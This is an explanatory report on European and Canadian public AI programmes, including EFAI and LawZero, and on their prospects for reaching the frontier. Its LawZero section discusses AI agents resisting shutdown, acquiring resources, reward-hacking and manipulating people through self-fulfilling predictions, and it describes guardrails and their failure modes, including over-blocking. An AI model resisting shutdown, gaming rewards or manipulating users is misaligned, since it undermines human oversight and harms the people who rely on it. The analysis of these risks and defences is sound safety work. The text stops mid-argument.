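# Public and nonprofit AI programmes in Europe and Canada and their prospects of building frontier models

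## Frontier models and the programmes in question

Governments and charities in Europe and Canada are paying for their own supercomputers, language models and research laboratories. A common motive is to depend less on AI from the United States and China. Some of these programmes aim to build frontier models, the small group that ranks as the world's best. Others have more modest or different goals, and it would be unfair to judge them by whether they build a frontier model.

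A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write text, program, answer science questions and operate software. An unchanged model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones appear. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has also used a definition by size, which counts a language model as frontier if its training took one of the five largest amounts of compute (computing power) at the time of publication. The two definitions usually cover the same models, but they differ when a developer trains a very good model with comparatively little compute, a case that matters a great deal to anyone with a public budget.

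### The frontier in December 2026

American companies hold the top four places in the Intelligence Index, which is published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests other companies' models. The index combines nine tests, weighted evenly across office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the order on 17 November: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had been in first place three weeks earlier, when the current version of the index launched on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

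Other tests rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it bad at software engineering. A frontier model also cannot necessarily do an employee's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

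Frontier developers change less often than frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. All five are American-owned, though Google DeepMind has its head office in London.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own machines, come behind them. A model's weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, has 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active at any one step. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 is available only as a paid service. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models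 that also come with their training data and code, so that others can reproduce or study the work. Most "open" models do not meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about data that the usual definition of open source requires.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

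Those figures probably make the open models look better than they are. Developers can train on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private questions or answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In cyber capabilities, where the stakes for governments are high, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months. All these comparisons leave out any models the leading companies have built but not released.

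### How developers make a model

Developers start by collecting enormous numbers of examples from across the internet. They then delete duplicates, filter out harmful or private material and put the rest into a form a model can learn from.

The next stage, pretraining, is usually the largest. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters after each mistake so that the next prediction is slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

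Developers then make the base model useful through further training, called post-training. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that runs. They test the model between rounds and continue until they are satisfied with the results. They also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons. However, a model's performance before release does not reliably predict its performance in real use.

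The last stage is serving, or running the finished model for its users. Every answer uses compute, and "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more. The same experts found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from later training and from extra compute during use, rather than from larger models alone. A programme that plans only for one big pretraining run therefore leaves out later training and serving.

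Two units measure the size of the job. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, for example 1.5 × 2.25. A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six FLOP for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Epoch AI estimates that training Alibaba's July 2025 update of Qwen3 took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to roughly 36 trillion tokens of text for a model with 22 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's largest estimate for any training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4 in 2025, or about a hundred times as much. That estimate is speculative, and companies often don't disclose how much compute they use, so there may have been larger runs.

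Laboratories book or rent computing time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, named after the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of this work. The French presidency announced in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) that the states behind the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a new nonprofit laboratory, plan to give it access to 100 million GPU-hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. How much training this allows depends on the chips, because a new chip performs far more FLOP per hour than an old one.

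Chips are the first of four inputs. Developers do not have to own them, and several of the largest rent them. Chips also need a large supply of electricity. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a European Commission report described in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

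The number of people needed is harder to estimate. Later training and data preparation take a great deal of labour, some of it routine and some of it work that only a few specialists can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from 2025 and before, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Turning funding into chips and power also takes time. The EU announced its fund for giant computing sites in February 2025, and the European Commission expects construction of the first site to start in 2027.

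### Three kinds of programme

Some of the programmes build computing infrastructure and leave its users to build the models. EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers. Its AI Factories are supercomputing sites with support services for AI developers. The planned AI Gigafactories would be much larger and mostly privately financed, and the EU and member states would buy computing time on them. Canada's compute strategy also uses public money to expand the computing power available in the country.

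Model projects use public money and public computers to build a particular model or family of models. OpenEuroLLM brings universities, companies and computing centres together to build open models for Europe's languages. Apertus is a Swiss model with published weights, training data and code. EUROPA is a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn that won an EU competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, in June 2026.

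Nonprofit laboratories are permanent organisations that have their own researchers and pay no profit to owners. EFAI, which seven European states launched on 2 December 2026, will be one. LawZero, in Montreal, is designing an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. Kyutai, in Paris, does open research with money from private donors.

These kinds of programme depend on one another. EFAI's states are offering it time on public machines, so its prospects depend partly on how well the infrastructure programmes do. Those programmes, in turn, need capable teams to build models on their supercomputers.

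Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train their own models and have had government backing, but unlike public and nonprofit programmes, they answer to shareholders and have to earn revenue. If Mistral built a frontier model, Europe would have one, but that would not show whether a public programme could do the same.

### What it means to compete

Politicians who want Europe or Canada to "compete" in AI may mean any of three things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

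The most demanding standard is to match the best model, which means releasing one that scores level with the leaders across a broad range of tests, including private ones. A developer cannot do this by imitation alone. Distillation, in which one model trains on the answers of a stronger one, is cheap and often works well. But because it requires an existing stronger model, it can bring a laboratory close to the frontier but not past it on its own.

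A laboratory might instead aim to stay a fixed distance behind the best model, such as six months. Open-weight developers are roughly in this position, which the newsletter Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". Holding that distance requires a series of models, because any single model falls further behind over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later.

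Spending also has to keep rising. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A laboratory that used compute as efficiently as the leaders could stay four months behind them with about 60% of their current compute (one divided by the cube root of five), or a year behind with 20%, but its compute would also have to grow fivefold every year. Good followers have needed less compute than this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, with perhaps eleven times as much compute. The GPT-5 compute estimate is speculative, so the ratio could be well off, but following does seem to take much less compute than leading.

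In the remaining sense, a frontier model leads in one chosen respect. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, while trailing the leader by 12 points overall. A model could also lead in quality in a small language, in openness, where the Swiss already do better than most of the industry, or in evidence of safety that an outsider can check. Almost any model comes first at something if its makers choose the category afterwards, so this test is meaningful only when a programme names its category in advance and somebody would pick the model for that reason.

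There are four competing proposals for using the public money. The first is for European states to pool it in a single joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. The second is to use public and charitable money to build AI that is safer by design, as LawZero proposes. The third is to fund open models for public use, which schools, hospitals and ministries could run and inspect themselves. The fourth is to leave frontier training to companies, with governments either securing guaranteed access to foreign models or backing firms such as Mistral and Cohere.

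## The case for a joint European laboratory

A training run costs the same whether the finished model serves five million Finns or 450 million people across the EU. Half the necessary money buys a model that is already behind when it comes out. Seven countries that each pay for a modest laboratory could therefore spend as much together as one large laboratory costs and still have nothing near the frontier. Supporters of pooling add that good researchers go where the computers and other good researchers are, often to California.

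Advocates of a joint European laboratory disagree about how much to pool. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants a laboratory that would cost tens of billions of euros. EFAI, the laboratory that governments have launched, is starting with a little over one billion euros and hopes to succeed with new kinds of model rather than larger ones.

### A CERN for AI

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, partly to stop their physicists leaving for the United States. They shared the cost of particle accelerators that none of them would have built alone. In 2017 the American psychologist Gary Marcus called for an AI laboratory on the same model. A year later, two new networks of European researchers, CLAIRE and ELLIS, asked governments for large, jointly funded research centres. In 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that assembles open datasets, petitioned for a public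 facility with about 100,000 AI chips. This facility was meant for training very large models, whereas the centres proposed in 2018 were mostly for scientific research.

CFG's proposal is similar in ambition to LAION's. The laboratory would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI in public hands, at a scale that no European university or government can now afford. In *Building CERN for AI*, the think tank estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, and expects most of the money to come from core contributions by the EU and the member countries. That is €10–12 billion a year, compared with about €13.5 billion for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for all fields, and a little over a billion Swiss francs for CERN.

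The estimate is also getting old. It comes from CFG's first report on the idea, published in 2024. The training compute of frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, far faster than chips have become cheaper, so a laboratory meant to hold the same position relative to the leaders would probably cost much more today.

CFG chose a Joint Undertaking as the legal form after commissioning a comparison from The Good Lobby, a public advocacy nonprofit. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU create separate bodies of this kind to carry out its research programmes. The Commission proposes the body, and the Council of national ministers adopts the regulation after consulting the European Parliament. The members send representatives to a governing board, and an executive director runs the daily work. The EU already has years of experience buying supercomputers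 through EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking.

CFG argues that a Joint Undertaking combines the accountability of an EU institution with the freedom of a technology start-up. The accountability is plausible, but the freedom is less so, because its employees normally come under EU staff rules, including pay scales, and start-ups don't hire AI researchers on civil-service pay.

CFG proposes tiered membership because a laboratory with a single class of member must either stay small or share its most sensitive technology with everyone who joins. With tiers, it could admit more countries over time and still restrict what members in the outer tiers can see. Canada, the UK and Switzerland are obvious candidates. Norway, Turkey and the UK already take part in EuroHPC, so the legal form can accommodate states outside the EU. Canada has no plan of its own on a similar scale, and an outer tier might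 be its only way to join one.

The comparison with CERN is weakest on how long the investment lasts. An accelerator keeps its scientific value for decades (the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 and physicists still use its data), and no company sells a better one. Competitors can overtake a frontier model within weeks. A CERN for AI would therefore have to buy the equivalent of a new accelerator every year or two, and the member states would have to agree each time to pay for it. CFG's figure covers only the first three years, and the members would need to expect further bills of at least that size.

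#### What the Commission calls a CERN

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called the planned AI Gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI". She had already compared a European AI research council to CERN in her 2024 programme for the Commission. That idea led to RAISE, whose pilot is a virtual institute with centres in 17 countries, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026).

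Neither the Gigafactories nor RAISE is much like CERN, which has its own staff, its own machines and a single site where people build things together. At the Gigafactories, whoever rents computing time will decide what to train, and RAISE links institutes that already exist. If ministers believe that Europe already has its CERN for AI, they have less reason to pay for one.

Nobody has yet budgeted for an AI equivalent of the frontier machine that CERN's members paid for within five years of founding the laboratory. The Commission could reply that pooling is the essential part and that large institutions start small. CERN's first accelerator, in 1957, was modest, but its second, the Proton Synchrotron of 1959, was briefly the most powerful in the world.

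### From the Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

In November 2025, France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative, which was to be a nonprofit laboratory. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed it as the best-funded nonprofit AI initiative in the world and took it as a sign that European governments had begun to take frontier AI seriously. CFG also warned that the hard part was implementation, and asked for a clear mission, a workable way of sharing resources, proper security, and leaders who understood both the technology and the politics.

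Drawing on an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January, in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, that thirty leading researchers backed the plan and that the launch was due in late March. The launch took place eight months later than that, in Paris on 2 December 2026. By then, Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland had joined France and Germany as founders, and the name had changed from the European *Frontier* AI Initiative to the European *Future* AI Initiative.

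That may be branding, but it fits what the founders now describe. In the Élysée announcement, they say EFAI is meant to do research that takes too long to pay off for venture capital and needs far more computing power and engineering than a university can provide. It is to do this research openly, keep talented people in Europe and give rise to new companies. This is a sensible aim, but a different one from releasing a model that scores as well as Claude or GPT. Press coverage has tended to confuse the two aims. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, for example, describes a laboratory for frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

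#### The first billion

The founders say that the first phase will provide more than €1 billion. Private partners have made an initial commitment of €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The two partners the founders name are Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and AMD, an American chip designer and Nvidia's main rival. (An American chip company is thus a founding partner of a laboratory for European sovereignty. Europe has no equivalent supplier to ask.)

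Some of the €800 million may not be cash. *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (DYD, 2026), citing AMD, reports a total of more than €800 million in combined budget and technology contributions. Chips from AMD or cloud services from Schwarz Digits would be useful, but they wouldn't pay salaries, and their stated value would depend on the price the contributor assigned to them.

The public contribution is mainly computing time. The 100 million GPU-hours a year that the participating states are "planning" to provide would continue for five years, totalling 500 million. It isn't clear whether the €1 billion includes that time, which makes a large difference to the overall total. If it does, the €800 million of private money leaves €200 million to cover 500 million GPU-hours, or €0.40 an hour. Renting an Nvidia H100 has typically cost around $2 an hour or more, and the electricity for one,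 before cooling, costs perhaps €0.10 to €0.15 an hour. So €0.40 might be a fair figure for what an hour costs a government that already owns the machine, but it is far below the commercial value.

The announcement lists the computing time separately, as something the states are "also" planning, so it is probably in addition to the funding. At €2 an hour, it would be worth another €1 billion, giving EFAI about €2 billion in resources over five years, or €400 million a year. Even then, CFG's laboratory would have at least 25 times as much to spend each year.

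None of the public contribution is firm yet. Paperjam's *IA*, a report from Luxembourg, notes that each state's precise commitment remains to be settled. The computing hours would tie up nearly half as many chips as JUPITER, Germany's largest supercomputer, has, and climate scientists and physicists already compete for time on machines of this kind. How the states divide the hours also matters, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. A small allotment on each of seven national machines would suit many medium-sized experiments much better than one big run.

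EFAI also needs to become a legal entity. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which three or more member states can set up with the Commission's consent. An EDIC is quicker to create than a Joint Undertaking because it needs no Council regulation. But it has a weaker claim on EU money, whereas a Joint Undertaking on CFG's lines would have the EU as a core funder.

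Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads IDEAS, a Polish research institute. IDEAS is also a partner in the RAISE pilot. The two schemes are already drawing on some of the same researchers, which is a weak sign that Europe may have too few for both.

Telecompaper expects operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027, at least 17 months after the first announcement. If frontier training compute keeps growing at its present rate, it will increase about tenfold in that time.

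### Whether new methods can replace scale

The founders introduce their research plans under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that early priorities included reinforcement learning, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), physical AI for robots and other machines, and world models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news story, gives models of the physical world as an example of the new architectures that EFAI will study. An architecture is a model's basic design, which determines what calculations it performs and in what order. Nearly all of today's language models use some version of the Transformer architecture.

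A world model learns to predict how a situation will change, particularly in response to the system's own actions. In one common version, the model turns camera input into a compact numerical summary, then predicts the next summary for each of several possible actions. A planning program compares the predicted outcomes with the goal, chooses the most promising sequence of actions and carries out the first step. The process then repeats with new camera input.

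Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the best-known case for this approach, notably in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. A model that predicts summaries can leave out the leaves and use its capacity for what matters, such as the fact that a cup pushed off a table will fall. People learn such things from far less material than a language model needs. If a machine could learn similarly, the amount of compute a laboratory owned would matter less.

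There is some evidence for this in robotics. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, then added about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The system could pick up and move objects in two laboratories whose robots had supplied none of the training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the video was a large input, and moving objects is very different from the programming, science and office work on which testers rank frontier models. A European laboratory that did this better than anyone would lead in one chosen area, but not overall.

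#### What happened with the Transformer

The Transformer is the best historical support for EFAI's bet. Vaswani and colleagues trained the larger version on eight GPUs for three and a half days (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). That is under 700 GPU-hours, which EFAI would use in about four minutes. The model beat the best existing systems at translating English into German, and almost every frontier model since has descended from it.

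The growth in training compute that followed is less encouraging. The 2017 model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. GPT-3, which in 2020 persuaded many people that such models could do far more than translate, took about 3.1 × 10²³, or some 14,000 times as much. Google researchers invented the 2017 model, but OpenAI, which had read their public paper, trained GPT-3.

Nobody could have known from the eight-chip experiment alone that the design would keep improving over that range, because it is hard to measure in a small experiment how fast error falls as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of its training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by roughly 11%. A different architecture may have a different exponent.

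Take an established design with an exponent of 0.05 and a new one with an exponent of 0.06, and suppose that the new one does 10% worse in a small test. Let C be the compute of a later run as a multiple of the compute in that test, and measure the error as a multiple of the old design's error there:

old design: error = C^(−0.05)

new design: error = 1.1 × C^(−0.06)

The two are equal when C^0.01 = 1.1, which gives C ≈ 14,000. Below that point the new design looks like a failure, and above it the new design wins by a growing margin. If the better exponent belongs to the old design instead, a newcomer that wins the small test will lose the large one. (The exponents for the new design are invented, but differences of this size are easy to miss in a test.)

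Researchers have seen such reversals in practice. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten designs at various sizes and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to explain why developers in 2023 needed so much less compute for a given result than developers in 2012. Tests of the period's important inventions in small models accounted for less than a tenfold saving. The largest part of what the paper could explain came from the switch to the Transformer from an older design, the LSTM, and this benefit grew with the amount of compute.

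This finding supports both sides of the argument. A new architecture can contribute more than all the small improvements combined, as EFAI's founders hope, but the laboratories with the most compute benefited most from the last new architecture.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) examined the same question across hundreds of models and estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This pace explains how capable followers have come close to the leaders on much smaller budgets. But growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement over the same period than better methods did.

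#### How far a small laboratory can get

EFAI could learn whether an idea was promising without training at full scale. Developers commonly train a series of small models, draw a curve through the results and extend it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. EFAI would have enough compute to extend such a curve much further than a university could, although a whole year's allocation, spent on a single run on H100-class chips, would probably fall short of the largest training run of 2025. That is a respectable amount of compute for research on new architectures, so the founders' claim to fill a gap holds up on this point.

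But OpenAI was extending a curve for a design it already knew well. With a new architecture, a laboratory has to test whether the curve stays straight. Prediction error is also only a stand-in for what users care about, and some abilities improve in jumps or get worse for a while as models grow. A laboratory with a promising curve has a good reason to ask for a bigger computer, but it doesn't yet have a model that anyone would choose over Claude.

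Another European scheme includes this second step. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* describes a contest run by Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation. Up to ten teams pursue the frontier in their own way, with up to €25 million each, and SPRIND drops some of them after every round. After two years at most three remain, and SPRIND will support each of them in raising up to €1 billion for its own laboratory. This allows for a fortyfold increase in money between showing that an idea is good and building something with it. Funding several teams also spreads the risk, which is valuable when nobody knows which architecture will work. EFAI could do the same inside one laboratory, but then each idea would get only a share of the chips.

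If EFAI finds a method that needs only a tenth of the compute, and the saving holds at full scale, it would offset about 17 months of growth in frontier compute, roughly the time between EFAI's first announcement and its planned opening. That advantage would last only until the leading developers adopted the method. Because EFAI is committed to open science, they could read about it when everyone else did and apply it to far larger computers. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, have already released world models.

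Openness still has advantages for a laboratory like this. Researchers like to publish, and some will accept lower pay for the chance. European companies could also use the results. Publishing is probably right if the purpose is to keep scientists in Europe and start new firms, even though Google can read the papers, but it defeats the aim of having a frontier model before anyone else. EFAI's founders would eventually have to decide which of these goals they want more, and CFG's request for proper security conflicts with the founders' promise of open science.

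OpenAI is an obvious but awkward precedent. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, close to EFAI's figure, and a promise to share its work. Donors eventually gave it about $130 million. In 2019, before GPT-3 but after it had seen what larger Transformers could do, it set up a profit-making arm, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. EFAI is backed by governments, which have more money than donors do. But if one of its ideas worked, those governments would face much the same choice, between finding many times more public money within a year or so and letting companies that already have the chips develop the idea further.

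## The case for safer AI: LawZero and Canada's public programme

Canada's nearest equivalent to EFAI is LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop a design called Scientist AI. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He wants a new kind of model because he thinks the kind the leading companies are building is dangerous, whereas EFAI's founders want new kinds partly because they cannot match those companies' spending. Since the launch, Canada and Germany have promised LawZero up to C$300 million.

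### Intelligence without goals

The leading companies are racing to build AI agents that plan and act to achieve goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI needs three properties to escape human control: intelligence, some means of acting on the world, and goals. Removing any one of them should remove most of the danger. A chess program, for example, has a goal but knows only chess. Scientist AI would have broad intelligence but no goals, and would only report probabilities and the reasons for them.

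Even goals that sound harmless can be a problem. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more money and computers, so a capable agent may resist shutdown whatever its developers trained it to do. Current training could also produce goals that nobody intended. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include cheating. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to imitate people, who sometimes lie and usually try to protect themselves.

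Many researchers at the leading companies share these worries but hope to make agents safe through better training and monitoring. If they succeed, the large sums spent on Scientist AI will have been unnecessary. Bengio and his co-authors reply that nobody can reliably estimate the risk, and that because human extinction is possible, society should develop an alternative before it needs one. This is a good argument for funding some alternative, but it isn't a reason to think Scientist AI will work.

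LawZero could be useful without winning the race to build the most capable AI. One planned use for Scientist AI is as a guardrail, a program that checks each action another company's agent is about to take and blocks it if the risk is too high. Scientist AI could also help scientists form hypotheses and choose experiments, or help researchers work out whether anyone can safely build much more capable AI. Bengio and his co-authors hope governments would find it easier to agree on limits for dangerous agents if people could get many of the benefits of AI without such agents.

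Companies have less reason to do this work, because customers pay for agents that get things done. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Taking most of its money from two governments makes it harder to resist government pressure. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has already described the funding as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different purpose from making everyone's AI safer.

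### From explanations to probabilities

Scientist AI is still a design, and LawZero has changed parts of it since 2025 but kept the central idea. Scientist AI would learn which statements are likely to be true, whereas an ordinary language model learns which words are likely to come next.

LawZero's approach starts with the training data. Suppose a website says that a certain herb cures cancer. A language model trained on this page becomes a little more likely to repeat the claim. LawZero would instead record that the website made the claim on a particular date, which is true even if the herb is useless. The system would have to use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the herb works. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running computer programs would enter the dataset as facts.

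Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this step contextualization in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They set out what it has to achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. That is a large gap, because somebody would have to label trillions of words this way, probably with the help of an existing language model, and a false claim labelled as fact would distort what the system learned afterwards.

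In the 2025 design, a component called the world model then proposes theories that would explain the data. (The world models that EFAI plans to study predict how a physical scene will change, but this one writes statements about causes and effects, in ordinary language or mathematics.) It weighs each theory by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first factor, the prior, favours simple theories. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its prior, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. The second factor favours theories that make the observed data likely. The world model samples theories in proportion to their weight rather than always picking the top one, so a theory with twice the weight comes up twice as often.

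Another component, the inference machine, uses these theories to answer questions. It takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and averages what every theory predicts:

P(Y | X, data) = sum over all theories of P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

No computer could calculate this sum in full, because there are too many theories. LawZero would therefore train a neural network to approximate the result, using examples that the world model generates. Bengio and his co-authors compare this with the board game Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but a program can use them to generate any number of practice games, which is how machines came to play Go better than people. If a fairly short set of theories can describe how the world works, the system would need much less real data than a language model does.

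The comparison is imperfect because we know the rules of Go exactly, while Scientist AI would have to learn its rules. A mistake in those rules would spread to every practice example. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind have generally done worse when the machine has to learn its model of the environment.

The 2026 version gives more of the work to a single network, the Predictor. For easy questions, it returns a probability directly. For harder ones, an Explainer proposes statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, then combines them into an answer. A person can read the statements and ask for more detail on any of them. This resembles the written reasoning of current models, except that training would penalise an explanation whose steps didn't support its conclusion.

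#### How the guardrail would block an action

Suppose an AI agent at a water company asks to install a software update on the computers that control the pumps. (The numbers here are invented.) The file may be genuine or tampered with. The tampering hypothesis takes four more bits to describe, so its prior probability is one sixteenth as large. But the file came from an unusual address, which is four times as likely if somebody has tampered with it. The odds of tampering are therefore 4 to 16, or a 20% chance.

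Installing a genuine update has a 0.1% chance of cutting off the water supply, and installing a tampered one has a 30% chance. The overall risk is:

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 6.1%

If the company has set the threshold at 1%, the guardrail blocks the update. A system that used only the likelier explanation would have put the risk at 0.1% and let the agent go ahead. The main safety benefit of averaging over explanations is that an unlikely explanation still raises the estimated risk when it would be disastrous if true.

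Refusing has risks too, because the old software may have a security hole. The 2026 design takes account of this by comparing the log-odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the log-odds if it doesn't. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that.) If the supply has a 2% chance of failing without the update, the difference is:

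ln(0.061 / 0.939) − ln(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 1.2

With a threshold of 0.7, about a doubling of the odds, the guardrail still blocks the update. But if keeping the old software carried a 5% risk, the difference would be about 0.2 and the guardrail would allow the update, even though installing it would be just as risky as before.

The instructions may also be unclear. A company might tell the guardrail to prevent harm to customers without saying whether an hour without water counts as harm. In the 2025 design, the guardrail checks an action against several plausible readings of the rule and can reject it if it breaks any of them. This is cautious, but a guardrail that always takes the strictest reading will block a lot of useful work.

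People still have to choose the threshold, and 1% would be far too high for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. If each of a thousand actions had a risk just under 1%, the guardrail would allow all of them and about ten would cause harm. For the most serious harms, the threshold might have to be one in a million or lower. Checking whether a predictor's one-in-a-million estimates are right is very hard because it takes many millions of cases.

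No one can promise a perfect guardrail for every rule either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output is forbidden. The proof does not cover how often a guardrail would make mistakes in practice, which matters more to the water company.

### Whether a predictor stays a predictor

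A predictor can easily become an agent. Someone could ask it what a skilled fraudster would do next to get money out of a particular company, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could run this loop without human help. The predictor still has no goal, but the predictor and the program together do, and they have all of the predictor's intelligence.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept this and recommend using another copy of Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers. They add that technical measures would not be enough without security and laws. Screening helps only while LawZero or someone it trusts runs the system, because anyone with the model's weights could remove the screening copy. LawZero calls AI a global public good, but it may not be able to publish its best model's weights safely. Supporters of public AI who want schools and ministries to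 run their own models would then get less from LawZero than from an open model.

It is harder to tell whether the predictor could develop a goal that nobody asked for. A system that learned to pursue long-run accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Some predictions also come true because they were made. If a trusted AI gives a bank a 90% chance of failing this week, customers may withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. If it gives a 1% chance, the bank may survive. Either prediction could turn out to be accurate, so if the predictor were free to choose between them, its choice would determine whether the bank failed.

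One remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody read its answer. The 2026 design also lets the predictor forecast the effects of publishing each answer, and leaves the choice between self-fulfilling predictions to separate code whose rules people can inspect. Most importantly, LawZero would never reward a predictor in training, or choose one version over another, because of what happened after people used its answers. A predictor would therefore gain nothing in training from manipulating people. Later events could enter the dataset for a future model, but only as ordinary observations.

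Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use this restriction in a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They first group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, when developers pick the predictors at random before training. Let C be the most that training could multiply that share. Then:

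probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

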